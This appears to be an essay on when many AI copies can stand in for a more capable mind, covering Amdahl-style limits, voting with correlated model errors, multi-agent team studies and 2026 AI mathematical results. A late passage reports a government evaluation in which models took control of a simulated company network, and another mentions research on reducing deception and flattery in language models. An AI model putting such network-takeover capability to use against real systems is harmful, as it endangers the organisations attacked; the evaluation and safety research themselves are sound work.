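Faster thought shortens only the part of a project that consists of thinking. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and the researchers spend 30 of them waiting, perhaps for cells to grow or a machine part to arrive. If they think 50 times faster, the other 70 days shrink to 1.4, and the project takes 31.4 days, making it about 3.2 times faster. With infinitely fast thought it would still take 30 days, making it about 3.3 times faster. Thinking 50 times faster therefore gives nearly all the benefit of infinite speed, and thinking 5 times faster gives more than half.

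If *w* is the share of a project's original time spent waiting and thought becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*) times faster. The same formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, gives the limit on how much a program can gain from extra processors when some of its steps must run in sequence.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thought 5 times faster | Thought 50 times faster | Infinitely fast thought |
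|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 34 | 100 |

The waiting-time calculation conflicts with Davidson and Houlden's formula at high speeds. In their formula, thinking 50 times faster speeds up progress about 7 times, and the gain keeps growing without limit as thought gets faster. The formula assumes that more and better thinking can make up for a fixed supply of experiments indefinitely, an assumption they call important. The waiting-time calculation assumes that it can't do so at all. Real research probably lies between the two, since a researcher with time to think can often find a shorter experiment but usually can't do without experiments.

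Yudkowsky suggested that whether a field's laboratories close at night shows whether it spends most of its time waiting. A laboratory that closes so that its researchers can sleep, as most do, must be held back more by its people than by its instruments. Astronomers and particle physicists, however, schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators, and he thought that doubling the speed of every astronomer would only make them more frustrated about telescope time. Pure mathematicians, at the other extreme, hardly have to wait for anything.

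But waiting can still take up a large share of a project's time in a laboratory that closes at night. The instruments may be idle for 16 hours a day and still become the main obstacle once the researchers think 50 times faster. Yudkowsky recognised this and expected fast thinkers to work on building faster instruments, though he thought this would take longer than rewriting a program. He also thought that if an AI could predict protein structures by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology might follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, and the nanotechnology has not followed, but he had in mind a much more capable AI that would also do the rest of the work.

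Waiting for people slows a project in the same way as waiting for cells to grow. If human review took up 30 percent of a project, speeding up everything else could make the project at most 3.3 times faster. In a September 2026 account of its own research, OpenAI predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It names computing power as another constraint.

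A fast copy can work on a second project while it waits on the first. It therefore finishes more projects in a year, but no single project finishes sooner. If each discovery depends on the one before, the copy cannot begin the next project until the current one ends.

### Speed and intelligence

An early version of the intelligence-explosion argument, which Hutter quotes from Yudkowsky's 1996 writing, relied entirely on speed. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the research. After two years, the AIs are twice as fast. The next doubling still takes them two years of subjective time, but only one calendar year. Later doublings take six months, then three months, and so on, so in theory the speed becomes infinite within four years. By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer thought faster hardware would matter much, because the serial speed of chips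 had barely improved since 2004 and he expected more from better algorithms.

Hutter asks whether anyone would become more intelligent in such a process. He considers an agent interacting with an environment, and supposes that extra computing power speeds up either or both. If both speed up equally, their interaction stays the same. People living in a simulated world would not notice that it was running a thousand times faster unless they could look outside, where everything would seem to have slowed down. Outsiders would see them living faster but making the same decisions as before.

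If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. Hutter compares this to having colleagues who suddenly answer your questions much sooner. Your decisions would be better informed, until you could no longer take in all the answers.

To a fast copy doing research in the ordinary world, by contrast, the environment seems slow. The copy has little new information but plenty of time to reflect on what it has. Hutter expects the extra reflection to lead to better decisions, but he suspects a limit because there may be only so much to learn from a fixed amount of information.

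Hutter concludes that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. If two programs always give the same answers and one gives them sooner, it is not obvious that the faster one is more intelligent. But he admits that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, because many AI algorithms give better answers when they have more computing power. Given the same deadline, a faster copy can consider more possibilities and choose better. Under the definitions used here, this is still quantitative superiority if a human-level mind with more time would have made the same choice.

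Hutter also considers using the extra computing power to add inhabitants to the simulated world. Each would be no more intelligent than before, but a larger society could produce more inventions a year. The society as a whole might even become more intelligent, just as an ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant. He does not take this for granted, because he sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more people take part.

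## When many minds can replace a better one

Extra minds help a great deal with some tasks and hardly at all with others. A thousand people can count the ballots in an election far sooner than one person, but they can't interpret a live speech in Hungarian if none of them knows the language. More minds can make up for less ability when the work splits into parts, when someone can recognise a good answer, and when the minds don't all make the same mistakes.

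### Searching for an answer

The simplest way to use many copies is to have each of them attempt the same problem and keep any solution that works. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

When *p* is 1 percent, 100 tries give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 500 tries give 99 percent. When *p* is one in a billion, a million copies trying once each have only a 0.1 percent chance. Reaching even odds would take about 700 million tries, or 700 per copy. If *p* is zero, no number of tries helps.

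An average success rate may not show how many problems a model can't solve at all. Suppose a model succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts at a set of problems. If its chance is 1 percent on every problem, 100 tries at each will solve 63 percent of them. But if its chance is 2 percent on half the problems and zero on the rest, 100 tries at each will solve only 43 percent, and no number of tries will solve more than half.

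Someone also has to recognize the successful try. Suppose *p* is one in a million, and the test for good answers accepts one wrong answer in a thousand. A million tries will then produce, on average, one right answer and a thousand wrong ones that pass the test. More tries don't help, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Lean's proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, so a search for a formal proof can use enormous numbers of copies. Checking a new theory of ageing, however, might take decades of experiments.

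*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates how much depends on recognising the right answer. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, and the best single model on 90.5 percent. The paper suggests that the models collectively "know" the answers and that voting fails to extract them. That seems too generous, because if each question had four options, 15 random guesses would include a right answer 98.7 percent of the time.

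### Splitting the problem

A search is much easier if each part of the solution can be checked separately. Suppose a discovery needs ten ideas, and each try at any one of them has a 1 percent chance of success. If researchers can tell when they have found each idea, they need an average of 100 tries per idea, or 1,000 altogether. If they can only test all ten ideas at once, a complete try has one chance in 10^20 of succeeding. A billion copies, each making one such try per second, would need about 3,000 years on average.

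Dividing a problem helps most when each part can be tested separately. An engineer can test a fuel pump before anyone has built the rest of the engine, and the agents that translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could check each subtask on its own. The parts of a new scientific theory may not allow this, since some can look wrong until the others are in place. Even when work splits well, doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the speed, and the parallel penalty measures this shortfall.

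### Voting

If nobody can check an answer directly, a group can vote on it. The mathematical case for voting goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains that the theorem concerns an odd number of voters choosing between two options. If the voters err independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, a larger group is more likely to choose correctly, and that probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

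For *n* voters who are each right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where *k* is the number of voters who are right and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them. With *p* at 60 percent, three voters reach the right answer 65 percent of the time and 101 voters reach it about 98 percent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, 101 voters choose correctly just 2 percent of the time. A vote makes the group more confident in whatever its typical member already tends to believe, so it is a poor way to find an idea that most experts would reject. (With many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as the wrong votes are scattered.)

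Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Averaging many votes cancels the errors peculiar to each voter, but it leaves the errors they share. If the correlation between any two voters' errors is ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, then *n* voters provide as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent voters. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

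| Correlation between voters (ρ) | 9 voters | 101 voters | 1 million voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With ρ at 0.2, even a billion voters are equivalent to at most five independent voters. Five independent voters who are each right 60 percent of the time have a 68 percent chance of a correct majority, so the billion can do roughly that well at best. The formula is exact for averages and only approximate for majority votes, but the gap between 68 and 98 percent is so large that the approximation hardly matters.

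### A billion Einsteins

Voting is less useful among copies of one model because they share the same blind spots. Their responses to the same question still differ a little, because the software that runs a language model usually picks each token partly at random, following the probabilities the model assigns. Two copies may therefore try different approaches, but they will still tend to agree about which approaches look promising.

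A reader commenting on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* objected that a billion Einsteins might all ignore quantum physics, because each would expect little to come of it. Another comment was that copies could waste effort even when they divided the work. If each took one page of search results and followed the references that interested it, their shared interests would keep leading them to the same papers.

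The example is a little unfair to Einstein, whose 1905 paper on light helped to found quantum physics, although he never accepted its standard interpretation. The objection also treats two problems as one. If every copy thinks an idea is unpromising, a manager can still assign some of them to it. In a workforce of a billion, reserving one copy in a thousand for long shots would leave a million copies to work on them. But if no copy thinks of the idea, the manager can't assign any to it. Even when copies can be assigned to a long shot, they still have to convince the rest. Without a decisive experiment, the others may dismiss a good result for the same reason they neglected the idea.

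One reply is to vary the prompts, for instance by asking one copy to argue against a proposal and another to approach it as a chemist. There is only weak evidence that this makes the copies' errors independent. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model in three ways to decide whether speakers at city council meetings were members of the public. The three versions were right 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 percent of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

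*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even less benefit. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and adding more randomness barely changed this number, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. These are tests of judgement, however, and prompts may be much more useful for assigning copies to different topics.

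Developers could instead train groups of copies on different material, though it has to differ in substance. *Confidence-Credibility Aware Weighted Ensembles of Small LLMs Outperform Large LLMs* (2025) notes that networks with the same design, fine-tuned on the same data, often make highly correlated predictions. The paper also reports that a group of small models beat large ones at detecting emotion in text. So differences between models can sometimes make up for lower individual ability, at least on a narrow task.

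Kohli's panel combined models from different developers but was still right only 72.0 percent of the time, against 71.8 percent for its best member. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Pairs of models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports a somewhat better result from mixing three families of small models. This raised the ceiling on a team's effective size from about 1.2 members to 1.9 on hard multiple-choice questions, and from 1.8 to 2.9 on mathematics problems. The paper's measure also counts agreement on right answers as redundancy, so it probably understates how useful the teams were.

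Models' errors may not become more independent as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors. Perhaps this is because their remaining mistakes are on trick questions or questions with a wrong answer in the key. If not, a panel of different models would gain less from its variety as the models improve.

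People also make correlated mistakes. Kohli estimated that panels of human annotators were about twice as independent as the models, but treated the answer most annotators chose as correct, so the estimate could not detect errors that most of them shared. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from three companies, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of that 0.77 comes from events nobody could have foreseen, since a surprise makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. I think the models are probably less independent than people, but these comparisons do not establish by how much.

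Shared mistakes matter much less in a search with a reliable test. If 999,999 copies make the same mistake and one finds a valid proof, the developer has wasted some computing power but has the proof. The ceiling of 1/ρ applies to a vote, where wrong answers count against the right one.

### Kasparov versus the World

The best-known human experiment of this kind took place in 1999, when the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. The World Team had about a day to vote on each move. Roughly 50,000 people from more than 75 countries took part over four months, as Nielsen describes in *Kasparov versus the World*. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but he said he had spent more energy on this game than on any other in his career, and that he often couldn't tell who was winning.

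Voting alone would probably not have achieved this. The former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an earlier online team that coordinated much less. For Kasparov's game, Microsoft, the organiser, set up a discussion forum and appointed four strong teenage players to recommend moves. One of them, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, read the forum closely, corresponded with grandmasters and built a public tree of possible moves and replies. Volunteers could use the tree to divide the work, exploring different branches and skipping those that someone had already refuted. It also helped them recognise good moves, since anyone could test a claim by playing out the line. The worst votes did little harm because they were few and scattered. On one turn, 2.4 percent of voters chose an illegal move.

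The team's most admired move came from a single person. Krush and Regan (1999), in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, recount how Krush found a new queen move for the tenth turn while looking at positions on an old pocket chess set, then studied it for more than a week and showed it to two trainers. The crowd's contribution was to choose the move, by a narrow margin. It followed her recommendation on each of the next 40 turns.

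One tournament player who commented on Nielsen's essay thought that Krush and a few grandmasters had done the real work. The commenter expected three grandmasters analysing together, at a move a day, to be favourites against Kasparov. The commenter also estimated that Kasparov was only about 150 rating points stronger than Alexander Khalifman, one of the grandmasters who helped. A player rated 150 points below an opponent should still score about 30 percent under the standard rating formula. The World Team nearly closed this small gap, with plenty of time and good organisation. The game does not show that 50,000 weak players could have closed the much larger gap between them and Kasparov.

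The crowd's trust in Krush also made its votes highly correlated. Later computer analysis showed that the game was a draw until move 54, when Krush and others on the forum recommended a losing pawn move. Another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, had suggested a move that would have held the draw, but the voters followed Krush.

Later games had mixed results. In 2025, 143,000 players helped by five coaches drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world number one. According to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, 35 percent of them voted on the fifth move for a tempting blunder that would have lost a piece, and the move lost the vote by only 700. A year earlier, Viswanathan Anand had beaten a team of around 70,000, as Paul recalls in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*.

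### Science as a crowd

Science is a much larger and more successful example. The 2015 paper that gave a precise measurement of the Higgs boson's mass had more than 5,000 authors. None of them could have built the accelerator and detectors and written the software alone. Scientists can divide their work like this because they publish results that others can use without repeating the research, and because experiments and proofs often let them test one result before they have the next. The calculation about ten ideas suggests how much this testing helps, since each confirmed result saves later researchers from having to guess everything at once.

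Many scientists can still make the same mistake. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's 1912 proposal that the continents move, and opinion changed only in the 1960s, after surveys of the sea floor produced new evidence. Another thousand geologists with the same training would probably have rejected it too in 1930. Copies of an AI model could also use new evidence to correct a shared mistake, provided that someone paid for research that none of the copies expected to be worthwhile.

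It is less clear how far science depends on its best minds. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection, so a field can evidently lose one great scientist and still make the discovery. But all four were exceptional, so their examples don't show that a larger number of average scientists would have done as well. A million copies of an AI as capable as an average scientist might also fail to make such discoveries. A million copies of an AI as capable as a top scientist would all be exceptional, but they would lack the variety of a group of different scientists.

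### Ten thousand chickens

In online debates about AI, sceptics sometimes argue that 10,000 chickens would not make a superhuman intelligence, even if their brains were wired together. A chicken has no chance of proving a theorem, so more tries don't help. Chickens also can't divide a proof into parts or recognise one they produced by chance. The claim about wiring is less certain, because 10,000 chickens have about 25 times as many neurons as one person. Vinge similarly allowed that cleverly rewiring a dog's brain might make a difference.

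Hutter's simulated society has a similar limit, because adding inhabitants leaves each one's intelligence bounded, even if their algorithms improve. The society therefore could not reach an insight that has to form within a single mind if none of its members could reach it.

The chicken argument is much weaker when the minds can already do science, because they can often break a problem they couldn't solve all at once into steps they can manage. People's failure to solve a problem is also weak evidence that they can't. Suppose a researcher has one chance in 10,000 of solving some problem in a year. After 1,000 researcher-years of work, there would still be a 90 percent chance that nobody had solved it. A million copies with the same chance, working independently for one year, would almost certainly solve it.

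But a human-level mind may have no chance at all of solving some problems, and people might be no better than chickens at telling which ones. If a more able mind solved such a problem and human experts could follow the solution, they would know that they could recognise a right answer, but not whether a million of them could have found it, because an idea that is easy to follow may be almost impossible to think of. If they could neither follow the solution nor test its results, they would be in the chickens' position, and adding more experts would make no difference.

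## What AI systems show about numbers and ability

Researchers have often tested the effects of extra attempts and of better models separately, on small tasks such as school mathematics and programming exercises. The famous results of 2026 are harder to interpret, because a company trying to solve a great problem uses both its best model and as many copies as it thinks worth paying for.

### More tries with the same model

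In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues popularised measuring how often at least one of a model's repeated tries succeeds. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) applies this measure to GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems. A weak model answered 49.1 percent of the problems correctly with one try, and gave at least one correct answer on 83.6 percent with eight tries.

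This is a large gain, but if the model had a 49.1 percent chance on every problem, eight tries would have solved 99.5 percent of them. Its chances must vary widely between problems, so extra copies may do little for the hardest ones.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) varies both the number of tries and the amount of training. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of tries. For example, if the exponent were one half, the success rate after each fourfold increase in tries would be the square root of the previous rate. A model that solved 25 percent of the exercises with one try would solve 50 percent with 4 tries, 71 percent with 16 and 84 percent with 64.

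The paper fitted its formula to 32 tries or fewer, using models trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute in a 10^26-operation run. These data cannot distinguish an exercise that a model would solve once in a million tries from one that it would never solve, so they don't show that enough tries would solve everything, even though the fitted curve approaches 100 percent.

All these figures also assume that someone can spot the right answer. In the GSM-Plus experiment, a judge model that compared answers in pairs captured between 77 and 80 percent of the possible gain. A judge that scored each answer separately did worse as the pool grew, because it gave several answers the same top score. With eight answers, this happened 93 percent of the time. The pairwise method was less reliable on repairs to real software, where it captured 69 percent of the possible gain for one model and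 27 percent for another.

More tries can even make the choice harder. A common method, best-of-N, generates *N* answers and keeps the one a scoring model rates highest. As *N* grows, so does the chance that one of the answers is wrong but scores highly. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) constructs cases in which best-of-N and majority voting both fall short by a fixed amount, even with infinitely many answers. These are worst cases, but *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites experiments with a similar pattern, in which the gains from voting and best-of-N levelled off, whereas failures with a perfect checker kept falling as a power of the number of tries.

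Other researchers have kept the number of tries the same and improved the model. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) describes using a second model to steer a model with 32 billion parameters by adjusting its predictions. On problems from AIME 2025, a difficult school mathematics competition, the steered model solved more with 4 tries than the original did with 16. The gap between the two models widened with extra tries, to about 17 percentage points at 16 tries, but it should have narrowed if steering had only saved the original model time. The original might still have caught up if both models had been given a thousand tries.

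### Teams that talk to each other

Agents in a team can read and respond to one another's work, unlike agents making separate attempts. In a debate, each agent sees the others' answers and revises its own over several rounds. In a mixture of agents, several agents write drafts and another combines them.

Such teams often beat a single agent, but they also do more thinking, so the comparison is fair only if the single agent can think for as long. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both the same number of thinking tokens and tested models from three families on questions that require several linked facts. *PACE* (2026) pools hundreds of comparisons from many studies, including theirs. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compares teams with repeated tries by a single agent, followed by a vote.

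| Source | What the team competed against | Difference in the team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *PACE* | One agent answering once | −3.2 points |
| *PACE* | One agent answering several times | −5.1 points |
| *PACE* | One agent with a similar amount of thinking | −1.2 points |
| Tran and Kiela | One agent, 100 thinking tokens | +7.7 points |
| Tran and Kiela | One agent, 500 thinking tokens | −1.2 points |
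| Tran and Kiela | One agent, 1,000 to 10,000 thinking tokens | −2.3 to −3.5 points |
| *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* | A vote among separate tries, similar computing cost | +1.3% (debate), +2.7% (mixture of agents) |

Surprisingly, teams did worse on average than one agent answering once, which takes much less computing power. Results varied widely, though, and teams did better in 37 percent of those comparisons. One study supplied half of the data, and if every study counts equally, the teams' average deficit shrinks to 1 point.

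Tran and Kiela explain their result with the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a piece of information can't make it more informative about its source. A summary that one agent sends another can leave things out but can't contain more about the original question than the first agent had. A single agent that makes perfect use of everything it has read should therefore need fewer tokens than a team. Real agents don't make perfect use of long texts, so a team can catch up when there is a lot to read. Teams also won when each agent had only 100 tokens, because the single agent had to stop in the middle of its argument.

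The content of the agents' messages may matter less than expected. *PACE* describes an experiment that replaced these messages with irrelevant ones, in a task where each agent held only part of the necessary information. The agents did no better with the real messages, although the irrelevant ones were longer, which complicates the comparison.

The small gains in the last row of the table come from broad sets of exam and reasoning questions. The paper that reports them also found that a larger model could be more accurate and cheaper to run than a small model with many agents or tries. A team of weaker models can evidently outperform its individual members, but in these tests a better model was often better value for money.

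Most of these questions are short enough for one agent to hold everything relevant in its working memory, so a team has little to divide. *WybeCoder* (2026) tests a task that divides more easily, in which agents write programs along with proofs that the programs do what they should. A single agent working step by step did better to restart from scratch after about 22 calls to the model, while a team that split the proof into smaller goals kept making good use of extra calls until about 1,200. Both used GPT-5, so the difference came from how the work was organised. Bertalanič and Fortuna propose that developers run a small pilot to find out which kind of task they have. The pilot estimates a number, β, which is close to zero if extra agents soon stop contributing independent evidence and positive if they keep contributing it.

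### Large teams and finished proofs

Translating a known proof into Lean suits large teams especially well. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents completed the first full formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The 1,000 agents later repeated the task in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the smaller team proved 30,300 theorems, used 29,500 of them in the final proof, and wrote 13 million lines of code, more than five times as much as Lean's main mathematical library. It also reports that the proof has no unproved placeholders and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

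The agents used about 97 percent of the theorems they proved, but this figure doesn't show how much effort they wasted because it leaves out failed attempts. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Anthropic had also tried the whole project several times before. Those earlier attempts supplied about 7 percent of the final proof's substantive lines.

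The successful run came only after the agents gained access to Prove2Me, a platform that arranges mathematical statements in a single tree and tracks which depend on which. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build it, says people and agents can work on different parts of the tree in parallel. Without such a tool, adding agents would presumably have helped less.

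Comparing the two Fermat runs gives a rough estimate of how much adding agents speeds up the work. The second run was about nine times faster. If the "dozens" of agents in the first team means 50, the second team was 20 times as large, which implies a parallel penalty λ of about 0.74 if nothing else changed. With 24 agents in the first team, λ would be about 0.6, and with 90 it would be about 0.9. Other things may well have changed, including the model, the coordination software and Anthropic's experience with the task. If these improved, the true λ was lower.

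None of this required a mathematical idea that people lacked. The agents saved time in formalising a theorem that people had already proved. Kevin Buzzard, a British mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

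Axiom Math, an AI company, did the same for a much longer proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its proof runs to about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to produce a version that a computer could check. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

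Two years earlier, a contributor to the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2024) had suggested the classification as a standard challenge for AI. The contributor thought the proof used much more elementary arguments than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, but was so long that it would be hopeless to ask people to formalise it. That is close to a definition of a task for quantitative superiority. People had managed to write the proof, so "hopeless" probably meant that nobody would pay for the formalisation or volunteer to do it. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* describes the original work, from the 1950s to the 1980s, as a collaboration across countries and generations.

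Axiom's agents later translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into roughly 16 million lines of Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the staff imposed only a loose hierarchy and the agents found their own tasks to do in parallel. The company had doubted that this would work, because thousands of definitions had to remain consistent. It had also trained its own models to be good at mathematics, so the project depended on the agents' ability as well as their number.

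Automated research on AI safety falls between translating a proof and making a discovery. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery, that public tests can measure, without making the models much less capable. The agents' best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers, and worked on a test that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

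The agents' apparently superior ability may mostly reflect the number of ideas they tried. The comparison uses their strongest methods, and a strong method can come from one excellent idea or be the best of many mediocre ones. Since the agents could measure how well each method worked, they did not need to know in advance which would succeed. Testing the same number of ideas from people and from agents, with equal effort spent on refining each, would help separate the two explanations.

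### Short proofs and the attempts behind them

A short solution to an old problem seems more like the work of a superior mind. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded operator (a kind of linear transformation) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum physics, must map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not.

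Specialists had been trying to prove the opposite. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts that Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 that every such operator has an invariant subspace, then withdrew it after a gap was found. Per Enflo, who had found counterexamples in a more general kind of space, argued for the same positive answer in 2023.

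Such failures may mean only that each specialist's chance of success was small. For instance, after 3,500 researcher-years without a solution, that chance could easily have been one in 3,500 per year. Claude worked on the problem for at least nine days. In that time, a million copies, each no better than one of these specialists, would do about 25,000 researcher-years of work and, at that rate, almost certainly solve the problem. A thousand copies would do 25 researcher-years and have less than a 1 percent chance.

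The result would therefore be good evidence that the model is better at this kind of mathematics than the specialists if a thousand or fewer copies worked on the problem, but hardly any evidence if a million did. The paper's closing note credits an internal research model and dates the proof to November 14, but doesn't state how many copies were used. Anthropic probably used far fewer than a million, since that many would occupy a large share of any developer's chips.

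The proof also built on an OpenAI result from October, which had solved an easier version of the problem. Claude read a construction from that result on November 5. It then replaced the construction's way of separating blocks with a method in which small perturbations link copies of the same block. A specialist who had read the October result might have had much better odds than one chance in 3,500.

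The correctness of the result is much easier to establish than its cost. Two independent checkers accepted the main theorems in Lean, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument. No computer can confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the one in the paper, and Anthropic lists a few technical differences between them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports a similar mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper, although Hansen thought the code did contain a solution.

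A proof can conceal how much work went into it, and a reader who sees only the proof might attribute it to a flash of insight. In the summer of 2026, Shanmu Jin, a neurosurgery resident in Beijing without advanced training in mathematics, set GPT-5.6 to work on Crouzeix's conjecture, a question about matrices that had been open since 2004. The model ran for 16 hours without internet access, sending subagents to explore different approaches and using competing audits to eliminate bad ideas. Infobae's *Dejó trabajando a la IA durante 16 horas y resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that it went through thousands of cycles of proposing, testing and correcting before it arrived at a proof, which Crouzeix then checked line by line.

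Eight days later, two mathematicians published a second proof that was only five pages and closer to traditional methods. They had also used GPT-5.6 to explore strategies. Their success suggests that people could have solved the problem with the right help, or perhaps enough time.

For the most famous results, the companies both improved the model and used a great deal of computing. OpenAI said that a group of agents had used a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The work took less than four days. According to El Mostrador's *La IA podría reescribir las matemáticas como las conocemos* (2026), the Royal Spanish Mathematical Society complained that the secrecy around the model made it hard to calculate how much computing power and human labour the work had actually required. An outsider cannot tell whether GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded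 with a hundred times as many agents.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 raises the same difficulty. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. The Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* reports that their work together produced more than 250,000 pages. A person writing ten pages a day would need about 68 years to write that much. The model may also have had ideas that no mathematician would have had, but the volume of writing makes it difficult to credit the proof to insight alone.

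Companies could make such cases more informative by publishing the whole process. Anthropic partly did this in August for an earlier result about the Riemann zeta function by releasing detailed transcripts with the paper. It also disclosed that the model's responses had expressed doubt about the finding and that the model reached the final result after some encouraging prompts. Transcripts of successful runs are most useful when published with a count of the failed runs.

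In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. The proof builds on a very complicated programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicist Edward Witten believes ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the obstacle was a shortage of people as able as Balaban. He thinks the other half of the problem, the mass gap, has no comparable groundwork to build on and is probably a long way from being solved.

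The mathematician Peter Woit thinks the achievement is smaller than the press coverage suggests. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official statement of the problem excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved. This affects how much of the prize problem remains, but Witten's remark about the work the model did complete could still be true.

### A test that one model never passed

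The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, has produced a much cleaner comparison. It gave three OpenAI models the same simulated company network and tested whether they could take control of it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to pass the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

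Eleven successes out of eleven would be unlikely if GPT-6 Astra's true success rate were below about 76 percent, so luck does not easily explain the difference, and neither does picking a lucky run from among many failures. The computer network also provides a clear test of success. However, a setup error gave the Astra models more access at the start than the institute intended, which made the test easier than planned.

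The result shows that one model is much better than another, but it doesn't rule out that enough copies of the worse one could match it. Suppose that GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 runs and failed them all. That would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 22 percent, in which case at least one of ten copies would probably succeed. It would also be consistent with a rate of one in 10,000, in which case about 7,000 copies would be needed for an even chance of at least one success, or with a rate of zero.

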